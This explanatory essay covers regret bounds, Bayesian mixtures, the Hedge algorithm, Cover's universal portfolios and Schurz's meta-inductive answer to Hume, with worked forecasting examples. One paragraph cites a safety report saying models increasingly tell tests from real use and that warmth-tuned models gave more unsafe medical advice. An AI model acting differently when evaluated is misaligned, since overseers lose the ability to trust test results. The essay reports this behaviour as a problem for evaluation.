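# Trusting AI Predictions: Guarantees Relative to Other Predictors versus Claims of Truth

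## Two ways to vouch for a predictor

A predictor is any rule that turns past observations into a prediction of what comes next. Weather services are predictors, and so are language models that put a probability on the result of an election. Two kinds of assurance can justify trusting a predictor. One is a proof that it will do almost as well as the best of a stated group of other predictors, and the other is a reason to think its probabilities are close to the truth. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving one item at a time, can give the first kind without assuming anything about where the data come from. The second kind generally requires assumptions about the world, which can fail without anybody noticing.

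### Five days of rain

On Sunday evening, two weather forecasters, Ana and Ben, each publish a probability of rain for every day of the working week. An AI also publishes forecasts, each the average of Ana's and Ben's. The last two columns of the table give total scores for two possible weeks of weather.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Brier total, only Thursday dry | Brier total, every day dry |
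|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 2.79 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.87 |
| AI | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 2.79 |

A loss is a number that measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known, with lower being better. The table uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose it rains every day but Thursday. The AI gave rain on Monday a probability of 0.7, so its loss that day is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Its losses on the other days are 0.04 on Tuesday, 0.09 on Wednesday, 0.36 on Thursday and 0.01 on Friday, which brings the total for the week to 0.59.

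Whether the AI's total loss of 0.59 is good depends on who else was forecasting. The stated set of rival predictors, here Ana and Ben, is called the comparison class. Each member is called an expert, whether it is a person, a program or a formula. A predictor's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Ben had the lowest loss that week, 0.47, so the AI's regret is 0.12.

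If the forecasts stay the same but the whole week is dry, the AI's total rises to 2.79. Ana's total is also 2.79, because the AI's five forecasts happen to be hers in a different order, and Ben's is 2.87. The AI has therefore matched the best expert, and its regret is zero. Its forecasts were still badly wrong, much worse than saying 50% every day, which would have given a total of 1.25. Adding a third expert who always says 10% would lower the best expert's total to 0.05 and raise the AI's regret to 2.74, even though the AI's forecasts would be the same.

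The other loss used below is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The AI's regret on log loss is 0.32 in the wet week and again zero in the dry one. The Brier score for a single forecast is never more than 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a predictor gives probability zero to something that then happens. Both are proper, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it actually holds. It is easy to choose a loss that isn't proper, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. With that loss, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. With the Brier score, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and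 0.30 by saying 100%.

### From a good week to a guarantee

Zero regret in one dry week describes only that week. A relative guarantee is an upper limit on regret against a stated comparison class, proved before the outcomes occur. In this example, we can prove one by hand by checking all 32 possible sequences of wet and dry days over the five days. The AI's largest regret is 0.40 on the Brier score, which occurs when Monday and Tuesday are dry and Wednesday and Thursday are wet. So on Sunday evening, anyone can certify, without knowing any meteorology, that the AI will finish the week no more than 0.40 behind the better of the two forecasters. This guarantee also holds in the dry week, but it doesn't help a farmer who put off the harvest.

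If that worst pattern of days recurred every week with the same forecasts, the AI's fixed average would fall another 0.40 behind Ana each time. Researchers want vanishing regret, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines as regret per round that tends to zero on all input sequences. The usual way to get it is a mixture, a predictor that averages the experts' predictions with weights that grow with their past success. For log loss, Sterkenburg shows that a suitable mixture of K experts never falls more than ln K behind the best of them in total, however long the run. That limit is 0.69 for two experts and 6.9 for a thousand. The next section gives the proof.

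A truth claim is a claim that predictions are close to what happens, or to the true probabilities, and not merely as good as rivals' predictions. In the dry week, any such claim about the AI would look very bad. Making one in advance requires an assumption about the weather. The standard assumption is realizability, which means that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses the predictor considers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rely on it openly in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, where they derive limits on the probability that an AI's action causes harm. The limits hold only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers and starts with more than zero weight.

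The rain example shows why this matters. Suppose we start on Sunday with equal trust in two hypotheses, that Ana's numbers are the true chances of rain and that Ben's are. If the days are independent, five dry days had a probability of about 7 in 10,000 if Ana was right and 4 in 10,000 if Ben was. By Friday night, Bayes' rule has therefore raised the probability of Ana's hypothesis from 50% to 64%. This update is correct if one of the two hypotheses is true, but the same calculation raises confidence in Ana even if neither is, although her forecasts were wrong every day.

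Calibration is a more modest property and, unlike realizability, something one can check from a record. A predictor is calibrated when events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of the cases, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Five days are far too few to tell. Nor is calibration enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated and no help at all in choosing a day for a picnic. (What can be proved about calibration belongs to the section on passing tests.)

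Real forecasts can also beat a rival without being calibrated. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022 against a leading physics-based system, which runs a set of simulations to show the range of possible weather. Three days ahead, a statistically corrected version of that system improved on the raw one by 14% on the Brier score for records, yet records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied. An AI model, WeatherNext 2, improved on the raw system by 24% and was nearly calibrated, with records occurring 97% as often as forecast. However, 9–17% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, were hotter than all of its simulations, compared with 39–45% for the raw physics-based system. Such misses do not prove the probabilities wrong, since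 any limited set of simulations will leave out some outcomes, but a user who took the hottest simulation as the worst case would have underestimated the heat.

### Batch and online guarantees

Relative guarantees differ in what they assume about the data. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on what can safely be built from a good predictor, compares two kinds. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor that has had enough training cases will on average do almost as well as the best fixed member of the comparison class on a new case drawn from the same distribution. An online guarantee assumes no distribution, and the predictor's total loss stays close to that of the best fixed member on any sequence of outcomes. The 0.40 limit in the rain example is a small online guarantee, since it holds in all 32 possible weeks.

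Both of these are comparisons with rivals, so the batch setting does not by itself guarantee that predictions are true. It does add a stable expected loss. If tomorrow's cases come from the same source as yesterday's, a developer can set some cases aside, score the predictor on them, and estimate its loss in use. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in his foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), points out that this expected loss, which statisticians call risk, has no meaning when no statistical source generates the data. Online theory therefore works with regret, the gap between the predictor's loss and a rival's, which can be bounded even when the size of either loss cannot be predicted.

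The online guarantee is the stronger of the two. As Cesa-Bianchi also notes, running a low-regret online algorithm on independent draws yields the ordinary batch guarantee. The research notebook *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) points to a result that extends the argument to draws that are not fully independent, provided their dependence on the past fades fast enough.

The batch guarantee holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Arbital calls it "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because data that people collect after training will normally differ from the training data. For example, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, so a model trained on past decades has to forecast in a different climate.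 The model may well remain skilful, but a batch guarantee does not promise that it will keep its lead over a rival. When they tested four AI systems on 2022 weather that broke local records going back to 1979, the systems still beat the physics-based rival on heat and cold at almost every record margin and forecast range, though their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme.

General-purpose AI is even further from meeting the batch condition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. In one case it cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more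 reliable models. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that test cases and deployment cases differ in ways a model can detect and may act on. The gap comes partly from a change of distribution and partly from benchmarks that never measured what their makers claimed. A developer who wants to rely on a test score in deployment has to rule out both problems, and it is hard to see how to do that for a system that answers anything from anyone.

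### When nobody can check the answer

People can check a rain forecast within a day, but many of the answers they want from an AI take far longer to check or can't be checked at all. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives two examples, a network that judges chess positions better than any human and a model that estimates the likelihood of future events. In each case a correct answer exists, but the person relying on the model does not have it.

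Arbital explains why training and testing an AI on questions whose answers we know is a less secure basis for trusting it on the rest than it seems. Many different rules would reproduce every known answer and differ only on the unknown ones. For instance, a predictor may have learned to give the answer its trainers would have given, including their mistakes. If no available data distinguish that rule from the correct one, no test can distinguish them either. In that case, we may be able to certify only how the AI's record on settled questions compares with its rivals'.

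Trust in an AI's predictions could rest on a guarantee that it will do about as well as the best of its rivals whatever happens, or on a guarantee that its predictions are close to the truth, given assumptions that may be impossible to confirm. There are three views on what should ground this trust. The first is that doing as well as the best available method is enough. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose argument Sterkenburg reconstructs, uses this idea to justify learning from experience at all, and Arbital proposes it as a foundation for safe AI. The second view, represented by the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues, is that safety requires a claim about the truth, along with whatever assumptions that claim needs. The third is that we should trust forecasts that pass tests, such as checks of their calibration or of whether answers to related questions are consistent.

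## How a predictor can be guaranteed to match the best of its rivals

A predictor that combines its rivals' forecasts in the right way can't end up far behind the best of them, and proving this requires no assumptions about the world. The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the predictor's method chooses outcomes to make it fail, because its rivals are scored on the same outcomes. The proofs are short, and the simplest needs only the fact that a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them.

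### A mixture under log loss

Ana's and Ben's daily forecasts also imply a probability for the whole week's weather, which is the product of the probabilities each expert gave to what happened each day. For the week in which only Thursday was dry, Ana's is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.091, and Ben's is about 0.194. An expert's total log loss is minus the natural logarithm of this product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Ana's total is therefore 2.40 and Ben's is 1.64.

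A mixture gives each expert i a starting weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. The probability it gives to any sequence x is the weighted average of the probabilities that the K experts give it:

M(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + … + w(K)P_K(x)

With a weight of one half each, the mixture of Ana and Ben gives that week a probability of 0.143.

The mixture forecasts each day by averaging the experts' forecasts using their current weights. Once the outcome is known, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. On Monday the mixture's forecast is 70%. It rains, and since Ben had said 80% and Ana 60%, Ben's weight rises from 50% to 57%. Tuesday's forecast is therefore 81%, slightly above the plain average of 80%. Multiplying the mixture's forecasts for Monday and Tuesday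 gives 0.57, which is also the average of the probabilities that Ana and Ben gave to two wet days, 0.42 and 0.72. The two calculations agree for sequences of any length, because the probability the mixture gives to each day's outcome is the average for the sequence up to that day divided by the average up to the day before, and the intermediate averages cancel when these ratios are multiplied.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Every term in the sum for M(x) is zero or more, so for any expert i we have M(x) ≥ w(i)Pᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

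−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) − ln w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the expert's. The mixture's regret against expert i is therefore at most −ln w(i), on every sequence of outcomes. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the proof in this form and allows infinitely many experts, as long as each starts with a positive weight. (The section on whether the comparison class contains anything good takes up his main case, a mixture over all computable predictors.)

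If K experts start with equal weights, this is the ln K limit given earlier. For 1,000 experts, the limit is 6.9, or 0.0007 per round over 10,000 rounds. The mixture reaches the full limit only if every expert but one gave the sequence a probability of almost zero. If 100 of the 1,000 experts did about as well as the best, the mixture's regret is at most about ln 10, or 2.3. For Ana and Ben, the mixture's regret is 0.31 in the wet week and 0.25 in the dry one.

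Unequal weights let us favour the experts we expect to do well, but the guarantee is weaker if we are wrong. The mixture can fall at most 0.69 behind an expert that starts with half the weight, but up to 13.8 behind one that starts with a millionth. If an expert gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight falls to zero and the mixture continues with the others. The limit applies only to the total, so a mixture that has done well for years can still fall behind by most of the allowed 6.9 in one round.

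### When predictions are simply right or wrong

Log loss makes the proof easy, but we often want to count errors or use other losses that range from 0 to 1. An obvious approach is to copy whichever expert has the best record so far. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, show that this often works well. The regret of this strategy is at most the number of times the lead changes. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average than the rest, the lead eventually stops changing.

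Following the leader can also go badly wrong. In one example, one expert's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the expert in the lead always loses a full point. Anyone who follows the leader therefore loses a point in each of those rounds, while each expert loses a point in only about half of them.

A learner that has to answer a plain yes or no can't be guaranteed to match the best expert, whatever rule it uses to choose whom to copy. Sterkenburg explains why in his paper on meta-induction. Suppose that one expert always says yes and the other always says no. An opponent who can anticipate the learner's answer can make it wrong every time, yet one of the two experts must be right at least half the time. To get the guarantee, the learner has to either state a probability or choose at random which expert to copy.

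Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the standard method, called Hedge or exponential weighting, in 1997. It works as follows.

1. Give each of the K experts a weight of 1/K.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability equal to its weight, and copy its prediction. The learner's expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
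4. Return to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how quickly experts lose weight for their mistakes. If η is very large, Hedge follows the leader. With log loss and η = 1, step 3 is Bayes' rule, and the weights are those of the mixture above.

The proof that Hedge works has two parts. The first repeats the argument for log loss. In each round, step 3 shrinks the total weight by some factor before rescaling. Over n rounds, these factors multiply to the average of e^(−η × total loss) across the experts, which is at least 1/K times the best expert's term. De Rooij and colleagues define a round's mix loss as minus the natural logarithm of that round's factor, divided by η. The total mix loss is therefore at most the best expert's total loss plus (ln K)/η.

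The second part compares the mix loss with what the learner actually loses. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the learner's expected loss in any round is at most η/8 more than the mix loss. Adding the two parts gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to move away from bad experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner responds too strongly to single rounds. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln K / n), and the limit is then √((n/2) ln K).

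For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so each error lowers an expert's weight by about 7% relative to one that was right. The limit on regret is about 186 errors. If the best expert is wrong 40% of the time, it makes 4,000 errors, and the learner's expected number of errors is at most 4,186, or about 42% of rounds. The actual number varies because the learner picks experts at random, but over 10,000 rounds its standard deviation is at most 50. No outcome may depend on the learner's pick for that round, or an opponent could again make the learner wrong every time.

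The guarantee is much weaker over short runs. After 100 rounds, the limit is 18.6 more errors than the best expert makes, so if that expert is wrong 40% of the time, the learner may be wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. After a million rounds, the gap between their error rates is at most 0.2 percentage points. The number of experts matters much less. Increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the limit over 10,000 rounds from 186 to 263.

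No method can do much better in the worst case, because the limit matches a known lower bound for losses of this kind. But many sequences are much easier than the worst case, and on these Hedge with a fixed learning rate may do worse than simply following the leader. De Rooij and colleagues built an algorithm, FlipFlop, that alternates between following the leader and a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate. Up to a constant factor, its regret is no more than that of following the leader, and it keeps Hedge's worst-case guarantee. Unlike the calculation of η above, FlipFlop doesn't require the number of rounds in advance. A simpler way to avoid that requirement is to guess the number of rounds, then double the guess and start again whenever the run exceeds it, which makes the limit larger by a constant factor.

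The limit of 186 is much larger than 6.9 because the learner may lose η/8 in each round. Under log loss, the mixture's loss equals the mix loss, so this term is zero. Sterkenburg notes that the Brier score also allows a limit that depends on the number of experts and not on the number of rounds, although the learner may have to combine forecasts by a rule other than a weighted average. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome does not allow such a limit. The strength of the guarantee we can prove about a predictor therefore depends on how we score it.

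None of these proofs requires the past to resemble the future. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes online prediction as a kind of bookkeeping in which the forecaster corrects past mistakes. In its simplest example, the forecaster's average forecast must match the average outcome, with rain again counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster can start with 0 and then repeat whatever happened the day before. After n days, its average forecast will be within 1/n of the true fraction of wet days, however the weather behaves. This forecaster has no knowledge of tomorrow's weather, so expecting its record to remain useful requires a separate assumption about how stable the weather is.

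### Universal portfolios

The information theorist Thomas Cover applied the same idea to investment in *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1991). The rivals are constant rebalanced portfolios, which keep a fixed share of wealth in each asset. When prices move, the investor sells some of what has risen and buys some of what has fallen to restore the shares. Putting everything into one stock counts as a constant rebalanced portfolio, so the best one in hindsight does at least as well as the best single stock.

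Rebalancing to a fixed split each period can earn far more than holding any single asset. Suppose an investor can hold cash or a stock that alternately doubles and halves, so neither makes any money over two periods. She starts with $100 and splits it evenly. The stock doubles, so she has $50 in cash and $100 in stock. She rebalances to $75 in each, the stock halves, and she ends up with $112.50. This is a gain of 12.5% every two periods, and no other fixed split does better. After 200 periods, she has multiplied her money by about 130,000.

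She could only know in hindsight that an even split was best, but Cover's universal portfolio doesn't require her to know it. In effect, it divides the money evenly among all possible constant rebalanced portfolios at the start and never moves money between them. The investor can do this in a single account by holding, in each period, the average of all the portfolios, weighted by the wealth each would have built up by then. In the example, she begins with half her money in the stock. After the stock doubles, the portfolios that held more of it have more weight, so she next puts 56% of her money in it. The stock then halves, and she is up 8.3% after two periods.

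Her final wealth is the average of the final wealth of all the constant rebalanced portfolios. Cover proved that, when price changes are bounded, the growth rate of her wealth approaches that of the best of these portfolios. *Universal Portfolios with Side Information* (Cover and Ordentlich, 1996) removed that condition and showed that, after n periods with m assets, the universal portfolio has at least the best constant rebalanced portfolio's wealth divided by (n + 1)^(m−1), however prices change.

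With two assets and 200 periods, we divide by 201, so each dollar in the example is guaranteed to become at least $650. Averaging over all the splits shows it would actually become about $34,500. Cover and Ordentlich also found a better method, which starts with more weight on portfolios that put nearly everything into a few assets. Its wealth is at least the best portfolio's divided by 2(n + 1)^((m−1)/2), which is about 28 here, so the guarantee rises to $4,600. They also show that, for each method, there are markets where it earns little more than its guarantee.

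Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, give a short proof of the first limit. Suppose a portfolio invests a fraction 1 − α of its money as the best one does and the rest in any other way. In each period, its growth factor is at least 1 − α times the best one's, so after n periods it has at least (1 − α)ⁿ of the best one's wealth. A fraction α^(m−1) of all portfolios are this close to the best. Setting α to 1/(n + 1) shows that at least 1/(n + 1)^(m−1) of the starting money was in portfolios that ended up with at least about 37% of the best one's wealth. Adding up the contributions of portfolios at every distance from the best removes the 37% factor and gives the full result.

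This is the log-loss mixture with money in place of probability. If the loss in each period is minus the logarithm of the factor by which wealth grew, a portfolio's total loss is minus the logarithm of its final wealth, just as a forecaster's is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The universal portfolio averages final wealth as the mixture averages probability. If it divided the money among only K portfolios, its wealth would be at least 1/K of the best one's and its regret at most ln K, by the same two-line proof. But there are infinitely many ways to split money between two assets, and no single one receives a positive share. The proof has to count all the portfolios near the best one, so the limit on regret becomes (m − 1) ln(n + 1), which grows slowly with time and is 5.3 in the example.

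In a horse race, only one bet pays, and dividing money among the horses amounts to giving each a probability of winning. Cover and Ordentlich show that this kind of market is the worst case for their limits, so in this sense investing in general is no harder than predicting which one of several things will happen.

As with the forecasts in the dry week, an investor can have zero regret and a terrible result. If every asset falls by 10% in every period, the universal portfolio and all constant rebalanced portfolios lose the same 10% each time. After 200 periods, an investor who started with $1 million would have less than a tenth of a cent.

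Adding cash to the list of assets does not prevent a large loss. With cash and one such stock, the best portfolio holds only cash and loses nothing, but the universal portfolio starts with half its money in the stock and moves it to cash gradually. After 200 periods, about 5% of the money is left. This is well within the guarantee, which only ensures that at least 0.5% remains.

### Real stocks and trading costs

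Cover tested the universal portfolio on pairs of New York stocks over the 22 years to 1985, rebalancing daily. The table gives the factor by which each investment grew.

| Pair | First stock | Second stock | Universal portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark | 8.9 | 4.1 | 38.7 |
| Commercial Metals and Kin Ark | 52.0 | 4.1 | 78.5 |
| Commercial Metals and Mei | 52.0 | 22.9 | 72.6 |

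The best constant rebalanced portfolio of Iroquois and Kin Ark held 55% in Iroquois and grew by a factor of 73.6. The best one for Commercial Metals and Mei grew by a factor of 103. Kin Ark was a poor investment by itself but paired better with Commercial Metals than Mei did, because the gain from rebalancing depends on prices moving a lot and separately. IBM and Coca-Cola moved almost in step, and the universal portfolio barely beat them. When Cover let the universal portfolio also buy Commercial Metals and Kin Ark with half the money borrowed, it grew by a factor of 98.4, compared with 262 for the best portfolio in hindsight.

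The guarantee explains very little of these results. Cover approximated the universal portfolio with 21 splits, in steps of 5%. For Iroquois and Kin Ark, this guaranteed at least 1/21 of the best split's 73.6-fold growth, or about 3.5-fold, which is less than either stock grew on its own. With all possible splits and about 5,500 trading days, the guarantee is only that each dollar would become at least 1.3 cents, or about 50 cents with Cover and Ordentlich's better method. The universal portfolio did well because many different splits of this pair did well, and Cover had chosen the two stocks for their volatility. He acknowledged that the portfolio might take a very long time to pull ahead of the stocks in it.

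He also acknowledged that he had ignored trading costs. Over the 22 years, the best split of Iroquois and Kin Ark outperformed Iroquois alone by an average of about 0.04% a day. An investor who moved 1% of her wealth from one stock to the other each day, and paid 2% to sell and 2% to buy, would lose that entire advantage.

Blum and Kalai proved that commissions barely affect the relative guarantee. If moving money between stocks costs a fraction c of the amount moved, the n in the limit becomes (1 + c)n. For two assets, 200 periods and a cost of 4%, we divide the best constant rebalanced portfolio's wealth by 209 instead of 201. However, that portfolio pays commissions too, so the universal portfolio stays close to a rival that earns less. With high enough commissions, the best constant rebalanced portfolio is the best single stock. Blum and Kalai tested the universal portfolio on 22 years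 of New York stock data, rebalancing monthly with a 2% commission on both purchases and sales. They "did not get the amazing gains in wealth" found without commissions, but the universal portfolio still did much better than the average stock in one of their two groups of stocks.

An investor who pays commissions would prefer to choose when to rebalance, but Blum and Kalai showed that no method can match the growth of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, even when trading is free. They imagine a market of two stocks. In each period one of them, chosen at random, loses nearly all its value while the other stays the same. An investor without foresight keeps about half her money per period on average. Someone who knows when the falls will switch from one stock to the other can keep about three quarters by rebalancing just before each switch, and the gap grows exponentially. Strong relative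 guarantees are therefore possible only if the comparison class is limited enough.

Later researchers tried to make the method faster and more profitable. The first implementations needed computation that grew exponentially with the number of stocks, a problem that *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* addressed. In *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates*, Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1998) proposed a simpler rule that also comes close to the best constant rebalanced portfolio. It usually earned more than Cover's method in Blum and Kalai's tests with commissions, although no proof covered its performance with commissions. In *Adaptive Universal Portfolios*, O'Sullivan and Edelman looked for a method with the same long-run growth and better early growth.

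Lam (2025), in *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment*, argues that methods of this kind earn far less in practice than the best constant rebalanced portfolio, and may eventually earn less than buying and holding a single asset. He proposes running several universal portfolios in rotation, such as one for each day of the week, in case returns follow a calendar pattern. In a test on 6,798 days of market data, the rotation earned more than Cover's method for every cycle length he tried, and more than the best constant rebalanced portfolio when he chose the length well. However, an investor would not have known the right length at the start, and the model does not include trading costs.

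*Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (2026) argues that a fixed split may be a poor standard for judging an investor in a market that keeps changing. It seeks guarantees relative to any sequence of changing portfolios, with a limit that depends on how complex the sequence is. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) includes the learner's trading costs in the regret. Its experts use between 5 and 126 days of past prices. In a test on the 30 Dow Jones stocks from March 2021 to February 2024, with a cost of 0.1% per trade, its account grew more than the alternatives. This result is encouraging, but three years of large American stocks is too little evidence to conclude that such methods make money in general.

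Cover's method is also used outside investment. Statisticians can test a claim about an average by betting against it at odds that would be fair if it were true, and treating large winnings as evidence that it is false. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, note that Cover's method keeps regret in this game to the order of ln n, and that no method can do better in the worst case. They construct a mixture that keeps this guarantee, but its regret eventually grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm if the claim is true and the data keep varying. When the measure of variation in their formula reaches a million, the double logarithm is about 2.6, while the single logarithm is about 13.8.

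When the assets are predictors, shifting weight between them incurs no trading costs. Blum and Kalai apply the universal portfolio to language models by treating the probability that each model gives to the next word as the return on a stock. Over n words, the combined model's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed mixture of the m models by at most (m − 1) ln n. For three models and a text of a million words, the bound is less than 28 in total, or about 0.00003 per word.

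## The view that matching the best available method is justification enough

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses the guarantees of the last section to answer David Hume's question of what reason we have to expect past patterns to continue. Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that learning from experience will work. But he argues that we can prove that a certain way of combining forecasters will do about as well as the best of them, and that this weaker result is reason enough to use it.

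### Hume's problem and Reichenbach's answer

Bread has nourished people so far, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what justifies this inference. Logic alone doesn't, because bread could turn poisonous tomorrow without contradiction. The fact that such expectations have usually come true doesn't justify it either, because concluding that they will keep coming true is another inference of the same kind. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, repeats Wesley Salmon's illustration of why this circular reasoning is worthless. Someone who always expects patterns to break can argue that this policy has failed until now, and that by its own rule it should therefore start to succeed.

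Bayes' rule doesn't avoid the problem, because its results depend on the starting probabilities. If every possible sequence of wet and dry days starts out equally likely, the probability of rain tomorrow is 50% even after a thousand wet days in a row.

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach gave up on showing that induction, the projection of past patterns into the future, is reliable. He compared our position to that of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. His version of induction, the straight rule, estimates the long-run fraction of wet days as the fraction so far. If this fraction settles down to some value as the days go by, the straight rule will find it. If it doesn't, there is no value to find, and Reichenbach concluded that every method must then fail, so induction succeeds if any method does.

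Sterkenburg lists several weaknesses in this argument. Infinitely many other rules would also eventually find the value, including one that forecasts certain rain for the first million days and then switches to the straight rule. More seriously, days can be perfectly predictable even when the fraction never settles. Suppose it is wet for one day, dry for two, wet for four, dry for eight and so on. The fraction of wet days swings between a third and about two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every day correctly. A clairvoyant could also predict every day correctly, even if the weather followed no pattern.

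Reichenbach replied that if a clairvoyant had a good record, induction would lead us to expect her to go on being right. However, he never developed a method that both predicts events and tracks rival predictors, and it is hard to see how the straight rule could do both. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* argues that two strategies can still rescue Reichenbach's approach, the first of which leads to Schurz's.

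### Schurz's two steps

Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which projects patterns in events such as the weather, from meta-induction, which projects the success of methods. The meta-inductivist has a pool of accessible methods, meaning methods whose predictions and track records she can see. She doesn't need to understand how they work, so the pool can include a clairvoyant or a computer program that nobody can explain.

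The first step is mathematical. A forecaster averages the methods' forecasts with exponential weights, as in Hedge, and lowers the learning rate as the record grows. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) bounds her average regret at 1.77 × √(ln m / n) for m methods after n rounds. The bound holds when losses lie between 0 and 1 and the loss of an averaged forecast never exceeds the average of the individual forecasts' losses, as with the Brier score. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.085. If one of the ten methods is a real clairvoyant, that method soon gets nearly all the weight.

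For yes-or-no predictions, Hedge has to choose at random, and its guarantee fails if outcomes can depend on the choice. Schurz considers this unacceptable because an answer to Hume has to cover every possible world. He proposes a team of meta-inductivists instead. If the weighted forecast is 73%, then 73 out of 100 members predict rain and 27 predict no rain, and the guarantee applies to the team's average success. Sterkenburg regards this as a roundabout way of stating a probability, and letting one forecaster say 73% does seem simpler.

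The second step is Schurz's empirical claim that in many fields some inductive method has clearly outperformed every non-inductive method, such as astrology or divination, and that the reverse has never happened. The optimal method therefore now favours induction. He doesn't think this argument is circular, because the theorem justifies trusting track records without relying on the past success of doing so.

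The argument shows that following the weighted average is optimal, not that it is reliable. A reliable method has a success rate above some threshold that is better than chance. Schurz agrees that nobody can prove in advance that a method is reliable, since there are possible worlds in which every method fails. In such a world, he writes, the weighted average may still be "the best of a bad lot". He adds that it can't succeed without competent methods to combine, so it always makes sense to look for better ones.

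Sterkenburg accepts that matching the best available method can justify a forecast, provided the guarantee covers the short run. If long-run success were enough, a rule could forecast certain rain for a million days and still qualify, and any forecast for tomorrow would be equally justified. A limit on how far a method can fall behind the best one, if it holds after every round, at least rules out long stretches of arbitrary forecasts.

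### When somebody invents a new method

The basic theorem compares total losses over a fixed list of methods, but people keep proposing new ones. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that still holds as methods are added. Otherwise, the case for following science could fail whenever a new rival appeared.

Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2021), which extends the theorem to pools that grow without bound, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The formula for a fixed pool suggests why the growth rate matters. If the number of methods doubled every round, the limit on average regret would stay at about 1.47, which is useless when no loss can exceed 1. With one new method per round, the limit would be about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds.

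Under log loss, a learner can compete with methods that arrive late by giving each one 1% of the total weight on arrival and cutting the existing methods' weights by 1% to make room. By the two-line proof in the last section, the learner's total loss from that day on can then exceed the new method's by at most 4.6. Each later arrival raises this limit by only 0.01, so it is still below 15 after another thousand arrivals.

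This answers most of the objection. The learner can't be held to what a method would have achieved before anyone thought of it, but nobody could have followed the method then either. Schurz says the same about methods that remain out of reach, which he considers irrelevant to what a person ought to do. A critic could still complain that the best of a poor pool is a low standard. (The section on whether the comparison class contains anything good takes this up.)

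### How good does the record have to be?

Having the best record isn't enough for the second step. Sterkenburg points out that science could have more weight than any single rival but less than all of them together. Suppose a pool contains a weather service with an average Brier score of 0.15 and 99 astrologers who average 0.20. With Schurz's weights, the service has about 20 times the weight of each astrologer after 100 days, but only 17% of the total. If the service forecasts an 80% chance of rain and all the astrologers say 10%, the weighted forecast is 22%.

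After 1,000 days with the same averages, the service has more than 99% of the weight, and the weighted forecast is just under 80%. So the argument assumes a record that is both better and long enough, and Sterkenburg calls this a very strong empirical premise. The premise is plausible for eclipses and much less so for share prices.

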